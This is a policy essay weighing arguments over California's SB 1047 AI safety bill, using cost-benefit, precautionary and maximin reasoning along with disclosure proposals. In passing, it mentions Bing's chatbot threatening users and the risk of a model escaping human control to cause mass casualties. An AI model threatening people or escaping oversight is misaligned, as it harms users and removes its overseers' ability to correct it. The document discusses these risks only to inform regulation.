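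Casado cited two false alarms as evidence that people exaggerate the danger. Many people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others had predicted that faked video and audio would skew the 2024 presidential election, and he had seen no meaningful example of it. These cases are a fair reason to discount the next confident warning, but they are poor evidence about a model with abilities that GPT-2 lacked. Casado invests in the industry that new rules would burden, which is a reason to check his claims but does not refute them.

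Like Newsom, Casado did not say what finding would be enough. Researchers can always run a larger trial, so his opponents could never be sure they had met his condition.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said the bill largely ignored discrimination and misinformation, for which there was ample evidence. She added that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised evaluation they could use to determine with confidence whether a system might cause a critical harm.

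Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on August 15 asking him to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them as saying the bill had "very little public safety benefit". Four days later, after the Assembly amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that it still lacked a basis in evidence.

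Lofgren's point about immature tests is a good reason not to make release depend on passing one, but a much weaker reason to wait for a demonstration of danger. If nobody can reliably test whether a model is dangerous, a legislator can infer little from the absence of evidence she cited. Ball, by contrast, expected testing by developers and the federal AI Safety Institute to give warning. Both can be partly right, since a test might catch a crude danger and miss a subtle one, but anyone who wants to wait for test results has a strong interest in better tests. Lofgren and Eshoo accepted this and pointed to their work on federal testbeds and research funding.

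### Three costs of acting too soon

Critics feared that early rules would target the wrong danger. For biological and chemical weapons, Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools an attacker needs. They argued that California could not stop someone in another state from releasing an open model that Californians would download. The case for controlling tools is strong wherever a weapon depends on scarce equipment or materials, but such controls do little about cyberattacks, for which an attacker may need only a computer.

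Early rules might also lock in safety practices before they mature. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, raised this objection in a comment attached to the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom for a veto in September 2024. He argued that a developer unsure what a court would call reasonable care would copy everyone else. Trying a new safety method would be a legal risk, and the whole industry might end up with the same weaknesses. The worry had some basis, because SB 1047 judged reasonable care partly by comparing a developer with similar developers. But the bill's other tests would have given some protection to a company with a better method and the records to prove it.

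The short letter calls for regulation "grounded in evidence" without specifying what evidence. It lists 228 signatories, though at least four names appear twice. The signatories include the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and many founders and investors, which shows that opposition extended well beyond the largest companies. Anyone could add a name through a form, so the list is not a survey of experts.

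Critics also feared that regulation would entrench the leading companies. Supporters often pointed out that only a few large firms would have to comply, but Lofgren and Eshoo worried that those firms could then shape the regulatory process to protect their power. Lemley noted that Google can afford a compliance department far more easily than a startup can. The bill's $100 million floor addresses much of this concern, but a startup that grew towards it would still have faced costs that its established rivals could absorb. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which is some evidence that they did not expect it to protect them.

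Of the bill's possible harms, academics stressed the loss of open research most. Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so their researchers depend on companies that publish their models' weights. Lofgren feared that developers would stop publishing weights if they were liable for what others did with their models. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who signed the open letter, warned that safety research would suffer too, because outside researchers need access to a model's internal workings. Fei-Fei Li predicted that the bill would "cripple" public and academic research, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill.

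The August amendments reduced this risk but did not remove it, because doubt about what later modification might bring out still matters more for a release that a company cannot take back. As evidence that developers respond this way, Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release advanced models in Europe, which she attributed to Europe's precautionary rules. One of the signatories, Jeffrey Quesnelle of the AI company Nous Research, said his firm had already begun moving its offices out of California.

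These examples make the regulatory burdens plausible, but most were forecasts. No frontier developer had yet worked under a law like SB 1047, and nobody had measured how much research it would have prevented. Todd O'Boyle of the trade group Chamber of Progress wrote beside his signature that the harms were theoretical while the damage to innovation would be "all too real", but in 2024 both were predictions. A demand for evidence has to apply to both, though critics can fairly reply that compliance costs are certain to exist, while the catastrophe may never come.

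### Resilience as the alternative

Governments that wait to regulate developers can still act against catastrophic risk in other ways. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly.

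Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. The third consists of defences such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections and mandatory reports of adverse events. They consider these three groups worthwhile however AI develops. The fourth, which includes wider access to open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

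They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that they leave society dependent on a few models whose flaws would affect everyone at once. Defences nearer the harm work whatever tool an attacker uses. Controls on dangerous pathogens, for example, hinder terrorists whether they use a chatbot or a textbook.

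Narayanan and Kapoor also have an objection that does not depend on how AI develops. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of AI risk are too poorly grounded to settle the controversy. In their experience, many scholars opposed SB 1047 because they thought it exceeded the government's legitimate authority. Their argument gives a moral reason to wait until a danger is demonstrated, since a demonstrated danger is harder for a reasonable person to reject. But a company that releases a risky model also acts on a contested belief, that the model is safe enough, and the principle does not protect people whom the company exposes to the risk without their agreement.

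Much of SB 1047, including its whistleblower protections, incident reports and published protocols, fits within Narayanan and Kapoor's programme. They call improved transparency "unconditionally helpful". Their argument applies mainly to the release ban and the duties that might have discouraged open models.

Resilience also has a timing problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics. Relying on general defences means counting on governments to build what they have so far neglected, which may take longer than passing a law on AI developers. Their comparison between AI and the internet as sources of information about bioweapons has also become harder to defend since Anthropic found a substantial difference between the two in a 2025 trial.

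### Later statements

Narayanan and Kapoor kept their view in a May 2026 essay announced in Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its account of what makes an intervention extraordinary: it tends to restrict activity because of anticipated harms, it limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal processes of governance. SB 1047 only partly fits this description, because although it acted on anticipated harm and placed duties on developers for other people's misuse, it went through committees, repeated amendment and votes in both houses.

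Lofgren did not change her position either. On the day of the veto she said that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She had opposed only parts of the bill, and in August she and Eshoo had supported its whistleblower protections and welcomed its new public reporting requirements. Casado's firm, a16z, restated his approach in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, which asks that any new law clearly define the marginal risk it addresses.

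Ball's emphasis shifted more. After the veto he told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that transparency about safety plans was "a good idea in general" and one of the smarter ideas to come out of the bill. He later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours after he left, he still called himself a sceptic of regulation, but said he was concerned about where the technology might lead. His main fear was that society would lock itself into a bad course and so bring about the outcome it was trying to avoid.

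## The case for acting before any harm has occurred

Supporters of SB 1047 believed that California already had enough evidence in 2024 to require precautions, and that waiting for proof might mean waiting until a disaster happened. They addressed both how credible the danger was and how a government should decide when nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several rules for making such decisions.

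### Wiener's reply to the charge of science fiction

Critics often said the bill was based on fantasy. Reason quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley as saying that it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this". Lofgren thought the bill neglected present harms and called the risks it did address hypothetical and existential.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill did not focus on "Terminator" risks. He was worried about models that could help someone create a new pathogen or carry out cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, harms he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". He also listed nine other bills from the same session on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, because California usually takes up such problems one bill at a time. After the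 veto, he told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that it was "not science fiction at all" (*California Blinks*). He said people were already trying to cause the harms in the bill, and the question was whether AI would make it easier.

This answers the charge that the risks are fantasy fairly well for weapons and cyberattacks, since only the model's help is new. It is less convincing for the bill as a whole, which also covered mass casualties caused by a model acting with limited human oversight. And the fact that some people want to carry out such attacks does not show that a model would help them much.

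Wiener's evidence on that point came mostly from experts and developers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. An expert who had tested one model intensively said such tools had gone from worthless to "quite good" within a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named weapons-related capabilities as a potential threat from their own models. Wiener called the risks "well-documented", which overstated what trials had shown by then. Anthropic's 2025 trial later gave his expectation better support.

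Lofgren had also objected that the testing standards the bill relied on did not yet exist. Wiener pointed to a detailed draft from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology and replied that a legislature will never legislate if it waits for completely clear standards. This overstates the point, since a legislature can set a deadline for acting on the best standard available. But a duty of reasonable care can start before the standards are final, because a court can judge a developer by what was known at the time.

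### Medicines, aircraft and open models

Yoshua Bengio (2024) defended the bill in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an opinion piece that Wiener's office helped to arrange and Fortune published on August 15, 2024. He argued that AI developers should not "grade their own homework", since society does not let makers of medicines, aircraft or food do so.

Regulators do not wait for a new aircraft to crash before they ask whether it is safe, and they expect the manufacturer to supply the evidence. The analogy between aircraft and frontier models is good on this point. But regulators know from long experience how aircraft fail and which tests predict failure, and nobody has comparable knowledge about frontier models.

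SB 1047 also required much less than medicine or aviation law does, because no regulator had to approve a model. Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers' "self-assessments of risk", which seems inconsistent with his remark about homework, although the annual outside audit would have provided some check. If the analogy with medicine and aviation holds, it justifies a stricter law than SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, supported the bill because he wanted "legislation with real teeth", according to a press release from the California State Senate.

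Bengio's other main argument was that releasing an open model is irreversible. He cited one that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms forbade this, but, he said, "now the model is released and we can never go back". The example shows that nobody can recall an open model, but it is not evidence that a model could cause mass deaths.

Governments often improve safety rules after an accident. This works if the accident is small enough to learn from and if someone can then remove its cause. The argument from irreversibility is that the lessons of a first AI catastrophe would come too late, because the deaths could not be undone and the model that helped cause them may still be on thousands of computers. The argument is strongest for human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn, but Wiener had set existential risk aside. After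 an attack that killed thousands, California could still legislate in time to prevent some later attacks. A cyberattack that did $500 million in damage also counted as a critical harm, even if it killed nobody, and most of that damage could be repaired.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) addressed this concern by proposing an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should accept a burden now to keep the option of preventing it later.

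Delaying an open release for testing is an option of this kind. Suppose a three-month delay costs the public $500 million in lost benefits, the model has a 5% chance of leading to a $20 billion loss, and testing would reveal the danger 80% of the time. If the company withholds the model whenever the test reveals danger, the delay prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $20 billion, or $800 million, and is worth its cost. If testing would reveal the danger only 40% of the time, the expected loss prevented falls to $400 million and the delay is not worth it. Lofgren's complaint about immature tests therefore matters a good deal here, because the delay is valuable only if somebody learns something from testing before it ends.

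Frontier AI clearly meets the condition of irreversibility when a company publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot undo harm the model has already caused. The principle also applies to legislation. If critics are right that early rules tend to become entrenched, a legislature should prefer rules that are easy to repeal or that expire unless renewed.

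### Expected value and the break-even calculation

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under the expected-value rule, a government chooses the policy with the highest expected value. To apply this rule, it needs at least rough probabilities and a common scale for valuing the outcomes, such as money.

A hypothetical duty costs $100 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, which is equivalent to 10,000 deaths if a government values preventing one death at $10 million. If the yearly chance without the duty is 0.2%, or one in 500, the duty prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2% × $100 billion, or $100 million a year, which equals its cost. At any higher chance, the expected loss prevented exceeds the cost. A yearly chance of 0.2% is about a 2% chance over ten years.

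In general, the break-even chance equals the yearly cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk that the duty removes. Courts weigh similar quantities in negligence cases.

| Duty and disaster | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Loss | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 million | 50% | $100 billion | 0.2% |
| Less effective duty | $100 million | 5% | $100 billion | 2% |
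| Costlier duty | $10 billion | 50% | $100 billion | 20% |
| Smaller disaster | $100 million | 50% | $500 million | 40% |
| Larger disaster | $100 million | 50% | $1 trillion | 0.02% |
| Cheap but weak duty | $5 million | 1% | $100 billion | 0.5% |

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error in any input shifts the answer tenfold. The inputs people know least about therefore decide real disputes. Accountants can probably estimate compliance costs within a factor of a few, but estimates of the yearly chance, which come mostly from surveys and expert judgement, differ far more. If that chance is one in 100,000, the duty in the starting case prevents an expected loss of $500,000 a year, while at 2% it prevents $1 billion.

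The share of the risk that a duty removes matters as much as the probability of disaster, though it gets less attention. A $5 million duty that removes 1% of the risk needs a higher probability of disaster to justify it than the $100 million duty does. This was a difficulty for supporters of SB 1047, because Wiener and Bengio both stressed that the bill mostly required what leading companies had already promised the White House and a 2024 summit in Seoul. If the companies would keep those promises anyway, the bill would cost them little but would also prevent little. Its benefit would come from holding companies to promises they would otherwise break under commercial pressure, which is why Bengio wanted legal commitments that bound competitors equally.

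The case also depends on disasters much larger than the smallest ones the bill covered. For a $500 million loss, the duty in the starting case would be justified only if the loss had at least a 40% chance of happening each year.

The calculation should also count delay as a cost. Suppose the duty causes a one-month delay each year in medical uses of AI that would save 1,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to about 83 deaths, or $830 million at the same value per life, and raise the break-even chance from 0.2% to about 1.9%. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2019) calls the possible benefits of new technology "miracles" and treats them as a mirror image of worst cases, because they too may combine a low or unknown probability with an enormous payoff. Supporters of SB 1047 could answer that the bill imposed no waiting period and that a company could run most tests while it prepared a release. This is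 a fair reply for the testing duty, but a ban on releasing a useful model would prevent all of its benefits while the ban lasted.

Break-even analysis can still help when nobody can give a single probability. Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) describes a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they cannot say where in that range the benefits will fall, because the lowest figure exceeds the cost. In the starting case, a legislature confident only that the yearly chance lay between 0.5% and 5% could adopt the duty for the same reason. If it could say only that the chance lay between 0.01% and 5%, the calculation would not show whether the duty was worth its cost.

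### Pascal's mugging

Expected value has a well-known weakness when the possible gains or losses are vast. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which holds $100, and promises to use magic powers to repay you a fortune. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. If he promises more than $100 trillion, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. He can overcome any doubt by promising more, so if you follow expected value, you end up obeying whoever makes the wildest claim.

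Arguments from human extinction can work in the same way. At $10 million per life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A duty that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of extinction then pays for itself if the original chance exceeds one in 400 million a year. No evidence about AI can distinguish one in 400 million from one in 400 billion, so the size of the imagined loss alone would determine whether the duty seemed justified.

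Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, come close to this form of argument. They contend that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, because the risk is "non-zero" and the potential harm is so large. A non-zero risk is far too weak a condition, because almost any disaster someone can describe would meet it. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. If those judgements are reliable, the probability is far higher than the mugger's.

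The usual remedy is a minimum threshold of plausibility, below which a possibility does not count however terrible it would be. Hopster reports that scholars of precaution seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a "far-fetched fantasy", but they have not agreed on where to set the threshold. A numerical cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and a government that ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore a thousand risks just below that level, even though together they came to about one in a thousand.

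Wiener's version of the argument hardly needs this remedy. If the loss is limited to $100 billion, the break-even chance is one in 500 a year, and people routinely insure against risks of that size. The risk that people will use models for cyberattacks is also realistic, since attackers have already used Claude Code. It is harder to judge whether a model could escape human control and kill large numbers of people, because the evidence is mainly laboratory behaviour and theory.

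### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Precautionary principles are meant for cases in which the probabilities are too uncertain for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the weak version, a lack of full scientific certainty is not enough reason to postpone measures against a serious or irreversible threat. Frontier AI easily meets this condition. The weak version rules out the argument that California had to wait only because scientists had not proved the danger, but it does not determine which measures to take or how much to spend. Ball could accept it and still oppose SB 1047 because of the bill's costs.

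The strong version of the precautionary principle requires action. Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that its strongest forms place the burden of proof on whoever creates the potential risk and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The February text of SB 1047, with its positive safety determination, leaned toward the strong version. The final text, with its standard of reasonable care, was closer to the weak version.

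Druzin and colleagues define the precautionary principle as a rule against postponing preventive measures for lack of certainty, which is the weak version. But they conclude that states have a positive obligation to regulate, which requires a stronger version.

Sunstein calls the strong version of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids every option, including doing nothing, which also carries risks. For example, releasing a powerful model might help a terrorist, but withholding it might deprive hospitals of a treatment or defenders of a tool for finding security flaws, so the principle forbids both.

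The objection defeats a principle that treats every possible harm alike, but it is weaker against one that ranks harms, because a legislature can ask which option carries the worse or more credible danger. Sunstein himself accepts paying to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, and in *Paralyzing Principle* compares this kind of precaution to "regulatory insurance".

Sunstein himself proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments should take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the burdens of acting are immediate and the benefits come much later. And some dangers involve what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where people can describe the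 possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities.

Frontier AI fits the last of these best, though loss of control fits it more closely than cyberattacks do, because cyberattacks leave records that analysts can use. The point about politicians is harder to apply. The legislature passed SB 1047, which is some evidence against a bias towards delay, but supporters could read the veto as evidence for one. The principle also doesn't specify how much to spend, since "special precautions" could mean an annual audit or a ban.

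### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin gives a definite answer where the precautionary principles do not. Under this rule, a decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. *‘We simply do not know’* quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B, you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might reasonably prefer A, so the rule suits cases in which you do not know the probabilities.

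Gardiner, who adapted his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, recommends maximin only if all of these hold:

- Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care little about what they would gain by taking the risk.
- The risky option could end in an outcome they cannot accept.

He adds a threshold of plausibility, so only credible threats count.

Mass casualties satisfy the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and the condition about probabilities holds at least partly. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he also thinks that regulators are rarely completely ignorant and can usually set some bounds, in which case a break-even calculation makes better use of what they know.

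How much a regulation sacrifices depends on the duty it imposes. Publishing a safety protocol or guarding a model's weights sacrifices few of AI's benefits, but stopping frontier model development would sacrifice what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

Strict maximin creates a further problem for moderate laws because it compares only worst outcomes. A duty that halves the chance of a catastrophe still leaves the same worst outcome possible, and compliance costs make that outcome slightly worse. Maximin therefore gives no reason to adopt the duty. It favours measures that remove the worst outcome or make it less severe, but those certain to remove it, such as halting development, fail Gardiner's condition about gains. A shutdown capability is easier to justify under maximin, since it might limit the damage a model does. Expected value is a more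 natural defence of most of SB 1047.

Sunstein also argues that if caution requires giving up almost nothing, nobody needs a special principle to recommend it. He adds that a society that spent heavily on preventing every uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for serious dangers it knows are likely. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, but Sunstein says that example now looks "badly out of date". The example is a reason to revisit any precaution as evidence arrives, though it does not show that the next worry is mistaken.

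Sunstein keeps a looser version of the rule, in which regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by guarding against it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single rule or formula can capture precaution.

People may also focus on worst cases for different reasons, which affect how they should respond to new evidence. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which means deciding pessimistically when nobody can assign precise probabilities, from risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight whether or not the probabilities are known. If good tests show that the danger is small, people moved by ambiguity should relax, but those moved by risk avoidance might still want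 precautions even after learning the exact odds.

Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when "wait and learn" is imprudent. Ball and the bill's supporters expected different amounts of warning, so they disagreed about whether waiting was imprudent.

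## The case for requiring disclosure and testing first

Waiting improves the evidence only if somebody is collecting it, and AI companies hold much of what legislators would want to know. Some researchers therefore argue that gaps in the evidence are a reason to regulate, provided the rules help to fill them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, makes this case and argues that a legislature that demands strong evidence before requiring any disclosure makes that evidence harder to get.

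### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it counts in favour of process regulation, which usually costs less and produces some of the missing knowledge.

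A simple calculation shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a strict duty would cost $1 billion a year, and there is a 10% chance that models are dangerous. The duty would prevent $5 billion in expected losses a year if they are, and nothing otherwise. A legislature that knows only this should not impose the duty, because it would pay $1 billion to prevent an average loss of $500 million. If disclosure revealed whether the danger was real, the legislature could impose the duty only in that case, for a net gain of $4 billion a year. Because there is a 10% chance of that gain, disclosure would be worth $400 million a year on average. That would easily justify a disclosure law costing $20 million, even though disclosure doesn't prevent attacks by itself. The value of disclosure falls to $200 million if it reveals a real danger only half the time, and to nothing if legislators would ignore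 what they learned.

SB 1047 combined process rules, which covered test records, audits and incident reports, with a substantive ban on unreasonably risky releases. The bill also went further than Casper's group on security and shutdown. The group would have developers document their security measures and any shutdown procedure, whereas SB 1047 would have required adequate protections and a working shutdown capability.

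The distinction also affects the dispute over size thresholds. Casper's group agree that computing power and cost can be poor proxies for risk, and they would want careful cost-benefit analysis before a law used them to restrict releases. For a process rule, they argue, a badly placed threshold only makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible" beside the societal risks of AI. But a registration rule does not remove those societal risks, so the paperwork should instead be weighed against the value of the information it produces. A one-page registration passes that test more easily than an annual audit.

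### Why the existing evidence may mislead

Casper's group also argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a legislature that relies on it will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and institutional choices behind it. Other developers could have learned from such an account.

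Some effects are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily train a model to stop making openly hateful statements, but subtler biases remain in how it describes different groups of people. Tests can mislead too. The group cite Ren and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A record of safe operation can also mislead when the feared event is rare. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

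AI researchers often have ties to the industry. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Abdalla and Abdalla, whom Casper's group cite, found that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had worked for or received money from large technology companies. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that they stressed performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles.

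These findings make an absence of evidence less reassuring, but they do not make a catastrophe more likely. Some of the biases also do not favour the industry. Safety researchers design experiments to bring out bad behaviour, and a developer may gain prestige when people believe its model is dangerously powerful. Bias in either direction is a good reason to want more independent testing.

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid recording risks. Casper's group quote published legal advice that warns businesses against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may use the documents in court. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case that Ford lost after its staff had discussed a risk internally. Without a legal duty to keep records, a developer that investigates carefully may be worse off in court than one that does not investigate.

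### Fifteen objectives

Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory objectives. None of them assumes that a particular risk is real.

| Purpose | What the law would provide or require |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Show what exists | Registration of frontier models, basic information about each model, and records of computing power |
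| Assess the risks | Internal assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risk, and reports on use and effects after release |
| Describe the safeguards | Documents on security and on shutdown procedures |
| Let others check | Public access to redacted documents, comparison of developers' documents in court, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports |
| Trace AI content | Labels on AI-generated material |

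Most of these objectives involve documents, and the group expect documents to change behaviour only if outsiders can use them. A developer that knows a court may compare its safety records with a rival's has a reason to do better work. In February 2025, the group judged that the European Union at least partly met 14 of the 15 objectives, and that the United States fully met one, by having a national AI safety institute.

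The group respond to concerns about the burden on developers by saying that process rules are lighter than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to even the most demanding practices on the list, such as risk assessment and staged release. A law would still add to these commitments, because developers can leave bad results out of a voluntary report, while a legal duty can require them all to report the same things. The group's response is weaker for companies that have made no such commitments. An independent assessment can also delay a release, so a process rule may have some of the effects of a substantive one.

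Another worry is that disclosure will gradually lead to heavier regulation. Casper's group reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. They think it would be very precarious to argue that a democratic society needs protection from information about what it consumes.

This is a good answer if the information is balanced. But an incident database records only what went wrong, so legislators who read nothing else could overestimate the danger. Reports on how people use a model after release would help, because they show how many uses there are for each incident. A new agency may also seek wider powers regardless of the evidence. In the United States, opponents of compelled disclosure can also raise free-speech objections.

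### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues describes two cases, one of which is tobacco. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". In 1966 the government began to require a warning on cigarette packets, but only a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The four largest tobacco companies settled with states and territories in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

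In the second case, the harm was still in the future. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, projected that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25% by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil scientists later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to the California report. The company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

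Casper's group asks readers to guess who made three statements. They come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent Newsom about SB 1047. All three ask for better evidence before action, and they are hard to tell apart. But honest and dishonest requests for evidence would sound much the same, so the similar wording shows little about motive.

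The comparison with tobacco is also weak because researchers had counted deaths among smokers by 1965, while in 2024 nobody had counted deaths from a catastrophe caused by AI. The climate case is closer, since it involved predictions of future harm, though those predictions rested on better-understood physics. Both examples are also warnings that proved right. Someone who chose OpenAI's GPT-2 model or genetically modified crops instead would conclude that alarm is often mistaken. The California report says it is not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of oil and tobacco companies, and notes that many AI companies have called for transparency.

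The two histories do show that a company may know much more about a danger than the public does. This supports disclosure and independent checking even if the company is acting in good faith.

In September 2024, Transformer noted a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" and argued that they often implied that laws should leave catastrophic risks alone until more was known. Legislators can judge such a call by asking the critic what finding would be enough, and whether the critic supports rules that would help to produce it. The tobacco companies asked for more research while concealing their own. Lofgren, by contrast, supported whistleblower protections and federal work on testing, and Ball favoured transparency about safety plans. Newsom requested the California report in the same month as his veto. Casado, however, named no finding that would be enough. An AI company that asks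 for evidence deserves a stricter test than an outside critic, because it can publish what it already knows.

### How much evidence strong rules need

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), which Casper's group treat as part of the demand for evidence. The academics wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They wanted better research on risks, more transparency, early warning systems, technical defences and less division among researchers. They also proposed four milestones: a list of the types of risk, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to different conditions.

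Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague" and say that existing work arguably already meets them. A public database, the AI Risk Repository, had classified AI risks before the statement appeared. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had business ties that the statement did not disclose. The statement should have disclosed these ties, though they do not show that its argument is wrong.

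The two groups are closer than this criticism suggests. Both want more transparency, and both think uncertain evidence can count against strong rules. But the 2024 statement said that transparency requirements needed more study, including which models to cover and how much to disclose, whereas Casper's group would introduce them now and improve them later. The statement makes strong evidence a general condition for bans and similar limits, while Casper's group treats weak evidence as one consideration that a legislature may decide others outweigh. The statement never defines "highly committal", so the size of the disagreement is unclear. The groups disagree about a few rules if the phrase covers only bans on release, but about much of SB 1047 if it also covers annual audits or new liability.

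The California report, which appeared in June 2025 and shares several contributors with the 2024 statement, moved towards acting sooner. It neither supports nor opposes any bill. For risks whose evidence is growing but still inconclusive, such as AI-enabled biological attacks, it recommends rules that produce evidence:

- Companies should publish information about their safety practices and testing before release.
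- Independent evaluators should have legal protection when they test models in good faith.
- Whistleblowers should have clear protection.
- Developers and others should report harm that occurs after release, so that existing regulators can respond.
- Lawmakers should choose thresholds to suit each policy's purpose and be ready to replace the measure as well as the number.

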